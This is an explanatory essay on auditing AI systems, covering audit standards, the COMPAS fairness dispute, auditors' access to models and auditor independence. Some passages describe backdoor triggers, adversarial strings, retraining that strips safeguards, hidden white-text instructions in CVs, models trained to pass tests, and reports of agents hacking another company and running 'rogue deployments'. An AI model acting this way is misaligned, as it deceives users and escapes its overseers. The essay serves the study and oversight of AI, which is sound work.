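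The observers found that staff in some parts of the company had not heard of the document that turned the principles into working rules. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff tended to think of money and contracts. When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, an employee said he had tried and failed to get it from the outside partner.

Preparing for the audit also led managers to discuss the principles with their teams, and business areas set up procedures so that they would have something to show. Some staff worried that the audit itself was getting too much attention.

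Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system improved. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and a related study, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), had co-authors from the AstraZeneca office that helped run the programme. Mökander and Floridi's account of the obstacles is more persuasive than any suggestion of benefits, because the company had little reason to exaggerate its difficulties.

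### What 34 people in AI auditing reported

Other auditors met similar problems. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. Ten of the organisations audited governance, five audited algorithms, four did both, and four sold software for assessing AI systems.

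Most interviewees said companies wanted audits because of existing or expected regulation, and reputation was the next most common reason. The auditors concentrated on identifying risks and checking models, especially for bias. They spoke mainly to technical, risk and legal staff, and seldom to the people the systems affected.

Missing records often hindered audits. Many companies could not say where their data had come from, which models used it or why engineers had made particular choices. Some auditors spent much of their time helping clients create basic documentation, and several said companies were not ready for an audit. One auditor said several systems her organisation had audited were no longer in use, so it could not check them again.

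Many of the auditors had no specific measure of an audit's success. Some counted a finished report as success, while others checked whether the gap between groups had shrunk or the company had adopted their recommendations. Almost all the reports were for internal readers. Some auditors also rebuilt clients' models to reduce bias, and many acknowledged that the line between auditing and consulting was unclear.

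The interviews describe a period before the European Union adopted its AI Act. Schiff and colleagues approached 100 people, whom they found partly through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and nearly all the work they heard about was for private companies. The interviews therefore cannot show how common these problems are today, but they do suggest that auditors following a written procedure often find that the records they need do not exist.

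### Can good paperwork hide a harmful product?

A company can have clear policies and complete files and still have a harmful product, because reviewers may have overlooked the harm or managers may have accepted it. Mökander and Floridi concede that an audit of processes alone cannot verify what effects a self-learning system will have over time. *Outsider Oversight* criticises laws and proposals that favour audits which companies commission, pay for and run themselves.

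Defenders of process-oriented auditing reply that only this kind of audit can find the causes of a fault, or risks in unreleased systems. That claim is too strong, because an outside tester with early access can discover dangerous behaviour before launch, and engineers can sometimes find a cause by changing the training data and testing again. But a tester cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and no output test will reveal that the only employee who knew how to shut a system down has left, which an auditor might quickly discover by asking who would do it.

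Process-oriented audits are therefore worth doing, but auditors should give more weight to records of decisions than to policies. A record of a reviewer blocking a release, with the product manager's emails objecting, is much better evidence that a control works than 60 signed forms.

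## Legal, ethical and technical standards to audit against

A record of a reviewer blocking a release shows that the review can stop a product. To judge whether the reviewer was right to block it, an auditor also needs a standard for which products are fit to release.

Without a standard to audit against, nobody else can check the auditor's opinion. A patient who reads that a medical chatbot is "safe" cannot tell whether the auditor meant that it gives no dangerous answers or only that it gives fewer than the previous version did.

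### Accounting rules and AI standards

Financial auditors can usually avoid this problem because companies have to follow published accounting rules. If a company lists unsold goods at the $100,000 it paid for them, but could now get only $80,000 after selling costs, international rules require the lower figure. The auditor can report an overstatement of $20,000, and a second auditor could repeat the calculation. The two might disagree about how much the goods would sell for, but they would apply the same rule.

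AI auditors have plenty of guidance but few precise rules. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that carry out algorithmic audits or do closely related work. It warned that without widely used standards, outsiders will struggle to verify claims that a system has been audited.

Standards bodies were still drafting basic test methods and terms in late 2026. In August the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft method for designing AI tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In November NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, partly so that later standards would use the same terms. European standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for the technical standards meant to support the EU's AI Act.

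### Checking a company's own claims

When there is no outside standard, an auditor can still check what a company says about itself. Suppose a developer announces that its model refused 99% of 1,000 harmful requests. The auditor can obtain the requests, run them again, and read a sample of the answers to see whether the developer counted half-refusals as refusals. These checks can establish whether the claim is true, but not whether 99% is good enough.

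This kind of audit works best when the claim is specific, but it also gives companies a reason to make vaguer claims. If a developer replaces "refused 99% of harmful requests" with "we test our models for misuse", almost any testing would satisfy the new claim.

False claims about an AI system can have legal consequences even where no AI standard applies. Goodman and Trehu (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Auditing* that audits can support enforcement of consumer-protection law. If a vendor advertises a hiring tool as free of bias and an audit finds a large gap between groups, a regulator could treat the advertisement as deceptive.

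Financial auditors test managers' claims against an outside standard. If managers claim that their goods are worth $100,000, the auditor checks that figure against rules the managers did not write. An AI auditor who has only the company's own claims to audit against should say so in the report, because readers may assume that someone else set the standard.

### Legal criteria

A law has more authority than a company's promise, and a company cannot opt out of the law. But an auditor often has to turn the law into measurable criteria, and a court may later disagree with the auditor's interpretation.

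Under American employment law, for example, an auditor can calculate whether a hiring tool selects fewer women than men, but a gap does not settle whether the employer broke the law. The employer can defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative that would have disadvantaged fewer women. The auditor can help with each step, for instance by testing whether the scores predict job performance and whether removing one input would narrow the gap without making the predictions worse, but the court decides whether the employer's reasons are good enough.

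To audit the same tool against the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the auditor would ask whether the vendor had a lawful basis for training it on old CVs and whether the vendor collected more information than it needed. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a company producing credit scores can itself be making such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A vendor that had assumed only employers make decisions would have to reconsider whether the restriction applies to it, even though its software had not changed.

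Product-safety law often requires a maker to follow procedures and keep records, with fewer rules about results. But Mökander notes that AI in medical devices must meet specific performance standards in both the EU and the United States. The AI Act is less precise. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so an auditor needs a technical standard or a defensible argument to turn that word into a number.

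Luciano Floridi, Mökander and colleagues designed a procedure called capAI in 2022 to help companies prepare for the Act. It has three parts:

- An internal review protocol follows the system through design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. At each stage the company records what it did and who was responsible.
- A summary datasheet contains the information that the company has to submit to the EU's public database of high-risk systems.
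- An external scorecard tells customers about the system's purpose, values, data and governance. The company can choose whether to publish it.

For the hiring tool, the design entry might name the manager responsible and the jobs the tool is for. The evaluation entry would contain the test results and the reasons for accepting them, and the operation entry would identify who watches for changes in selection rates. An auditor could then compare these entries with emails, test logs and real decisions.

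The capAI procedure makes evidence easier to find, but the company completes the internal review itself, so it is not an independent audit unless an outsider checks the work. The procedure is also based on the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, which legislators changed before adopting it in 2024, so an auditor who uses capAI today has to update the questions first.

A legal verdict, even a correct one, holds only where the law behind it applies. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media without asking the people in them. Mökander considers it unclear whether this broke the law, but several European data-protection authorities fined the company for it. In the United States, a lawsuit ended in a settlement that barred Clearview from selling its database to most private companies. An auditor who reported only that Clearview's conduct was "lawful"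 or "unlawful" would have left unanswered which country's law applied and whether anyone should build such a database at all.

### Ethical criteria

Mökander quotes two questions that developers can ask about a product: "did we build the system right?" and "did we build the right system?" Ethical criteria are most useful for answering the second. Verma and colleagues, for example, list the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019, which include human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability.

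To audit a requirement such as "human oversight", the auditor first has to turn it into a question that evidence can answer. For the hiring tool, the question might be whether recruiters ever correct its mistakes. The evidence could be a log of how long recruiters spend on each rejected application and how often they reverse the decision. The auditor could also add some strong CVs with falsely low scores and count how many the recruiters reinstate. If they reinstate one in 50, the company would find it hard to argue that humans oversee the tool. If they reinstate 30 in 50, people could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough, so the auditor and the company should agree on a pass mark before the test.

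The principles can also conflict. To measure whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently, the vendor needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which many applicants would prefer to keep private. The principles of fairness and privacy don't specify how to resolve this conflict. The company might ask applicants to volunteer the information, store it separately from the CVs and delete it after the test, and the auditor can check whether it did so.

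Z-Inspection is a procedure for working through such conflicts. Roberto Zicari and colleagues published it in 2021, using the expert group's seven requirements as their criteria. It has three phases:

1. **Set up.** The organisers check for conflicts of interest, bring together people from several fields, and agree on which system and which uses they will examine.
2. **Assess.** The team writes realistic scenarios of people using the system and looks for ethical problems in them. Members first describe each problem in their own words, then match it to the seven requirements. They also ask what evidence supports the developer's claims.
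3. **Resolve.** The team recommends changes and explains any trade-off that it cannot remove.

The Z-Inspection team applied this to software in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. In a study of past calls, the software had recognised 84% of cardiac arrests, compared with about 73% for the dispatchers. But in a later randomised trial, dispatchers who saw its alerts recognised 93%, compared with about 91% for those who did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The team asked whether dispatchers would trust an alert that came with no explanation, and whether the software might work less well for some groups of callers, neither of which would have come up in a test of accuracy on all calls together.

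Mökander says Z-Inspection takes a lot of time and depends on subject experts. Different teams might also write different scenarios and find different problems, so the method's conclusions are harder to reproduce than a selection rate. It is better suited to finding problems than to deciding whether a system passes.

Mökander summarises an argument by Light and Panai that auditors should support a range of ethical approaches and leave each organisation's values alone. This is reasonable when a company is choosing between two defensible policies, but less convincing when the people who bear the risk, such as rejected applicants, had no part in choosing the values.

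### Technical criteria

Technical criteria are the easiest to test, once somebody has specified the measure, the conditions and the pass mark. A requirement such as "at least 95% accurate" is not enough, because if 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, software that never flags anything is 99% accurate and catches no fraud. A better specification would state the share of frauds the software has to catch and the number of legitimate payments it is allowed to block.

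Robustness concerns whether the system still works when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. An auditor could submit the same CV as a text file, a scanned page and a two-column document, and measure how much the score changes. Security concerns deliberate interference, such as an applicant hiding an instruction in white text that tells the model to rank the CV first. The auditor would report how many attacks were tried, how many worked, and what the attackers knew about the system. The report could describe the attacks using NIST's draft vocabulary, which classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

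Auditors can also use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with agreed scoring. It lets them compare products, but developers can train for it, and the tasks may not resemble the buyer's work. Under NIST's August 2026 draft, an organisation instead designs tests around its own objectives, in four stages. The results should be more relevant to that organisation but harder to compare with those of others.

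The best-known American framework covers management as well as measurement. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, first released in January 2023, is voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions, which an auditor could apply to the hiring tool like this:

| Function | What the organisation does | What an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Assigns responsibility, trains staff and keeps an inventory of its AI systems | The inventory, and the name of the executive responsible for the tool |
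| Map | Defines the purpose and setting, and estimates the likelihood and size of each impact | The decision to go ahead with the tool, and the risks known at that time |
| Measure | Tests the system in conditions similar to real use, and documents any risk it cannot measure | Test results by sex and ethnicity, with the limits of the tests |
| Manage | Uses the measurements to monitor and respond to risks | Records of what staff changed after a bad result |

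NIST says these actions "do not constitute a checklist", and users can choose which to adopt. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework leaves most thresholds to the organisation, including the risk tolerance that a system's remaining risk should not exceed. It also calls for the organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but does not specify a measure. A buyer therefore learns little from the phrase "audited against the NIST framework" unless the report also gives the measures and limits that the organisation chose.

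A buyer also needs to know which version of a standard the audit used. According to a note added later to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a White House plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 has a category on workforce diversity and an item on the environmental impact of models. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions of version 1.0 but is called the "SI Risk Management Framework", after an order described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Version 1.0 is the latest final text until NIST completes the new one. A voluntary standard can gain or lose requirements for political reasons, and a company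 that did not conform before could then conform without changing anything.

### COMPAS: one set of scores, opposite verdicts

The choice of criterion can decide the result of an audit even when everyone agrees on the data. American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with later arrest records in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Verma and colleagues repeat that conclusion as an established finding. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, argued that the same records showed the scores were fair.

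The figures below come from ProPublica's published counts. A "flag" means a medium or high score, and "reoffending" means a new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of all predictions that were correct | 64% | 67% |
| Of those flagged, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share flagged | 45% | 23% |
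| Of those who reoffended, share not flagged | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica compared error rates and found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe emphasised that a flagged defendant of either race had roughly a 60% chance of reoffending, so a judge could read the score in much the same way for both.

It might seem that a better tool could satisfy both sides. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why this is usually impossible, using four quantities for each group:

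- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

Correctly flagged reoffenders make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the tool wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV other people. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the non-reoffenders:

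FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Now take two groups of 1,000 people, and a tool with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both. The only difference is the base rate:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 210 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 of 500 | 90 of 700 |
| FPR | 0.30 | about 0.13 |

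The tool is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's measure, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet it is more than twice as likely to flag a person who does not reoffend in the first group as in the second. To bring the first group's FPR down to 0.13 while keeping its PPV at 0.7, the tool would have to miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. A useful tool cannot equalise PPV, FPR and the share of reoffenders missed unless the base rates are equal or it never flags anyone wrongly.

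Different base rates explain only part of the gap in Broward County, because PPV and FNR also differed between the groups. If white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants, with their own PPV and FNR unchanged, their FPR would have been 38% under the formula, compared with their actual 23% and the 45% for Black defendants.

There are good arguments for each measure. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, which favours equal PPV. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged, which favours equal FPR. Arrest records complicate both arguments because an arrest is not the same as a crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, their recorded base rate is too high and some flags that appear correct are errors. The formula still holds for the recorded figures but does not correct errors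 in them.

COMPAS was also challenged on legal grounds in 2016, when a defendant named Eric Loomis argued that its use in his sentencing had violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge but required written warnings about the tool's limitations.

An auditor cannot resolve this disagreement by collecting more data of the same kind. Somebody has to decide which errors matter most, and for a court system that should be a public authority, not the vendor or the auditor. The decision should come before the results, because otherwise a vendor could calculate every measure and adopt the one its product passes.

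### Audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund uses "audit-washing" for audits that are inadequate or lack clear standards, and that give false assurance that a company complies with norms and laws. A vendor could write a policy of "regularly checking for bias", check once a year, ignore the result, and pay an auditor to confirm that the check took place. It could then advertise the tool as independently audited. The auditor's report would be accurate, but customers would probably misunderstand it.

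The harm from a vague audit criterion can go beyond misleading customers. Goodman and Trehu note that an audit can be a condition for immunity from liability. Under such a rule, the criterion could protect a company from claims by people its product had injured.

ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* goes further, arguing that current fairness audits mainly make systems look legitimate and that algorithmic harm has persisted despite the growth of auditing. This persistence is weak evidence, because some harm would remain even if audits had prevented half of it. The warning about legitimacy is stronger, because a company can cite a favourable report in reply to complaints, even about problems the auditor never examined.

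Defenders of looser standards reply that it is too early to fix the details. For example, the AI Act treats explainability as important, but Verma and colleagues observe that it does not specify techniques for achieving it. They see a risk of conflicting interpretations, but also a chance to learn which methods work. Accounting also began with a loose standard. The British Parliament required a "full and fair" balance sheet in 1844, long before anyone had written detailed accounting standards. A precise rule can also be a bad one. The four-fifths rule, for instance, can miss large differences in rejection rates.

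This is a good argument for leaving some choices open, but not for letting the company make them in private. A standard could allow several measures of fairness and still require the auditor to record who chose the measure, when and why, and to publish results for the main alternatives. ProPublica published its data and calculations, so Northpointe and academic researchers could test its conclusion against criteria ProPublica had not chosen.

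## What auditors are allowed to see

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores through a public-records request to the Broward County sheriff, so it did not need Northpointe's permission. But it never saw how Northpointe calculated them. Most AI auditors have similar gaps in their access, which limit what they can conclude.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Grey-box access covers some of the internals. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the company built and uses the system, such as its code and training data. Brundage and colleagues add staff interviews and records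 of decisions.

In practice, an auditor might ask for six things:

| Access | What the auditor can conclude | Audits that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | How the product handles the inputs tried, on that date | Most technology-focused audits, including tests for discrimination |
| Queries with safeguards switched off | What the model could do for a user who got past the safeguards | Audits of dangerous capabilities |
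| Model internals | Whether the model has abilities or faults that ordinary prompts do not reveal | Audits meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Training data and code | Where a fault came from, and whether the company used data lawfully | Audits of privacy, copyright or the causes of bias |
| Internal test results and incident records | Whether the company's public claims match what it knew | Process-oriented audits and checks of specific claims |
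| Staff interviews | How people make decisions, and whether they follow the written procedure | Process-oriented audits |

Switching off the safeguards helps an auditor learn why a chatbot refuses a request. If it will not explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it may lack the knowledge, or its safety training may have stopped it from answering. The auditor can find out which by asking a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse.

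Even a little grey-box access can save a lot of testing. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks among them partly at random. Suppose the probability that it starts a harmful answer to a certain prompt is 1 in 10,000. An auditor who collects 3,000 answers has only a 26% chance of seeing this at least once, but an auditor who can read the probabilities could find that 1 in 10,000 figure with one query. Reading the probabilities helps only with prompts and openings that the auditor thinks to check.

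Researchers use the labels inconsistently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count reading a model's step-by-step reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues count permission to train the model further as white-box access, but Brundage and colleagues count it as outside-the-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do, not just give the label.

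### Why queries may not be enough

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and some failures have triggers that nobody would guess. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only one nine-digit code sets off. An auditor who tried a million different codes would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

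White-box access lets an auditor search for such a trigger more effectively, though it does not guarantee finding one. The auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model most strongly towards a failure, make those changes and repeat. The result is often a string of gibberish that no human tester would have typed, but that a malicious user could copy and paste.

An auditor who can train the model further can also look for abilities that safety training has hidden. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safeguards of large language models by retraining them on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor can run the same experiment to learn what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

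Casper and colleagues point out that asking a model to explain the cause of a fault is little help, because its explanation may not match how it reached the answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to please conservative or liberal users. To show that it doesn't, an auditor limited to queries can only collect examples of untailored answers. An auditor with access to the internals can also train a program to detect the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program can't tell the two groups apart, that is stronger evidence, but not proof, because the program may be bad at reading the model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such tools are imperfect. An auditor who tampers with the internals can also cause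 failures that no real input would produce.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Queries show how the system itself behaves, work on any type of model and carry less risk of leaks. The two papers are compatible, because the access auditors need depends on the conclusion they want to draw. Queries and applicants' records may be enough to measure whether the hiring tool favours men, but an auditor needs more than prompts that failed to elicit such help to conclude that a model cannot help somebody build a weapon.

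### Documents without people

Process-oriented auditors can instead have too much material. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

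This is an exaggeration, since auditors can search a million documents with software. But a search finds only what somebody wrote down and the auditor thought to look for. The minutes of a release meeting might record that managers "discussed the test results". An engineer who was there could tell the auditor that the managers had already announced the launch date and spent two minutes on the tests. The auditor would know to ask for the emails about the launch date, which would also show whether the engineer remembered correctly.

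Brundage and colleagues' list of useful access therefore includes talking casually with employees, sitting in on meetings, and watching staff do a piece of work from start to finish.

### What assessors of frontier models have been given

At the start of 2026, most outside assessors of frontier models could do little more than query them. Brundage and colleagues reported that assessors rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch, and rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation. In the best arrangements they knew of, assessors also got helpful-only versions of the model, some of its reasoning, a few internal documents, private assurances from the company and one staff interview. Some developers changed a model during the tests, which invalidated earlier results.

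Assessors were short of time as well. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week with each of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but usually too short to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest basic queries for a minor update, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a model whose abilities have increased sharply.

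Access widened during 2026, especially for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make these deployments highly robust. Nobody could have reached this conclusion by querying public products, because it depends partly on the companies' internal monitoring.

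The companies kept considerable control. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information. METR also disclosed that its need to stay on good terms with them affected which redactions it challenged.

METR has also used private evidence to disagree with a developer. In March 2026, after reading an unredacted risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but called several of the report's supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) found that a different Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey whose size and framing made it poor evidence about overall risk.

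*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) describes six days that assessors spent on OpenAI's premises, examining how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigation covered the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fixed dates keep a short investigation manageable but can exclude earlier warning signs.

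In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

### A right to look, or an invitation

The Companies Act 2006 gives a British company's financial auditor a legal right to see the company's books at all times and to demand explanations from its directors and employees. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads the auditor commits a crime. A British health and safety inspector can enter a workplace at any reasonable time, take samples and require people to answer questions. In the United States, an employer can turn away a federal safety inspector, but the inspector can come back with a warrant.

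AI auditors mostly rely on contracts for access. The company being audited can negotiate which systems they see, for how long, and what they may publish, or it can refuse access altogether. Some governments are starting to require access by law, but voluntary arrangements are still common.

A legal right of access discourages refusal, even though it does not guarantee a good audit, as the inspections of Piper Alpha showed. A financial auditor who is refused information can issue a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, which investors will notice. If an AI developer refuses to show an evaluator its incident records, however, the public may never hear that the evaluator asked. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions from unjustified refusals, with independent arbitration for disputes. This would work only if the auditor could publish the refusal.

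### Why developers set limits, and ways around them

Developers have several good reasons to limit access:

- **Security.** A company cannot recall stolen weights, and whoever has them can remove the safeguards.
- **Trade secrets.** An evaluator can use a model's word probabilities to work out parts of its design, and may also work for competitors.
- **User privacy.** Chat logs and incident records may include a user's medical questions or an employer's confidential files.
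- **Legal privilege.** The law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and showing them to an outsider can end that protection. Even British financial auditors and safety inspectors cannot demand privileged documents.

Attackers also target evaluators. In an August security update, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

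METR (2026) has also described how it protects developers' secrets. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. Staff practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews. They also learn that denying they have access to a model can reveal information, because people will notice when the denials stop.

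Casper and colleagues argue that such precautions can make the risk of leaks from auditors comparable to the risk from a developer's own employees. Employees may even pose a greater risk to trade secrets, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

Technical arrangements can reduce the trust needed. An auditor can write an analysis and send it to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return only the results, so the weights stay on those servers. The developer still has to check what the auditor asks for, because some combinations of results would let someone reconstruct the weights. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tested secure hardware for evaluations in which each side keeps its material private, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

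The auditor may also need to keep the test questions secret from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to three Google DeepMind researchers.

Often the simplest way to let auditors read documents and work on a model without restrictions is to bring them to a secure room at the company. International nuclear inspectors already work on site. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members can read the other side's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

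A company can also show the auditor everything relevant and restrict only what the auditor publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. But these restrictions can make an audit much less useful to outside readers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the risks, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence it had to leave out.

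In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers therefore know that an outsider saw the evidence and partly disagreed with the company, but they cannot judge who was right.

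Anthropic's chief executive has said the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. But Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An independent person who could read the full text and rule on each redaction would partly address this concern.

### Auditing without permission

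Outsiders can still learn a lot without the developer's cooperation. *Gender Shades* needed only photographs and access to commercial products. If a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can examine the model's internals or train it further. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR carried out without company involvement. But published weights do not give outsiders access to the company's incident records or unreleased models.

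An audit can answer some questions better if the developer can't identify the auditor. To find out whether a developer notices and bans people who use its chatbot to plan cyberattacks, an auditor has to look like an ordinary customer. If the developer knows which account belongs to the auditor, it can watch that account more closely.

Testing an AI system for misuse is difficult because the tests look like misuse. A researcher who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions 500 times is probably breaking the terms of service, and the developer may suspend the account during the study. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers, and cited users' privacy as its reason.

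The American computer-misuse law that worried Sandvig and colleagues is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sandvig and other academics challenged it in court, and in 2020 a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the act. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in another case in 2021. Researchers can still be sued for breach of contract, or prosecuted if they break into parts of a system that are closed to them.

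In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for researchers who test AI systems in good faith and report faults responsibly. Developers would promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. A suspension could stop a researcher from finishing the work even without a lawsuit. Developers reasonably fear that malicious users would claim to be researchers. An independent body could approve researchers in advance, though this would not suit tests that depend on secrecy. Brundage and colleagues also want protection to depend on following established good practice, and want injured people to still have someone to hold liable.

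The EU goes beyond protecting researchers and gives some of them a right to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet its conditions can get data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts, without undue delay.

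A researcher who wants non-public data applies to a national regulator. The researcher has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding, show that the data will be secure and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them. For example, a researcher might ask how often a video platform recommended self-harm videos to teenagers. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. To do so, it must claim that it does not have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative.

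The rules for non-public data took full effect only in October 2025. That December, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaches of the Act that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. Article 40 covers only designated services, so researchers cannot use it to see an ordinary hiring-software vendor's records.

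## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Even with full access, an auditor may report too little if the company under examination can choose a different auditor next year. Suppose an auditor finds that the hiring tool passes far fewer women than men. The auditor expects $500,000 in future fees from the vendor and thinks an honest report carries a 40% risk of losing them. An honest report would then cost the auditor $200,000 on average. To outweigh that cost, the penalty for a false clean report has to exceed $4 million if the report has a 5% chance of being exposed, or $1 million if the chance is 20%. If somebody other than the vendor chooses the auditor, an honest report no longer puts those fees at risk, and even a small penalty can deter a false one.

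Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most of auditors' bias towards their clients is unconscious rather than calculated. An auditor who wants to keep a client tends to find the client's explanation of a doubtful figure convincing. Penalties do little against a bias that auditors don't notice, which is a reason to change who chooses and pays them.

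### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an American energy-trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide debts and losses. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised Andersen's auditors on accounting standards, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

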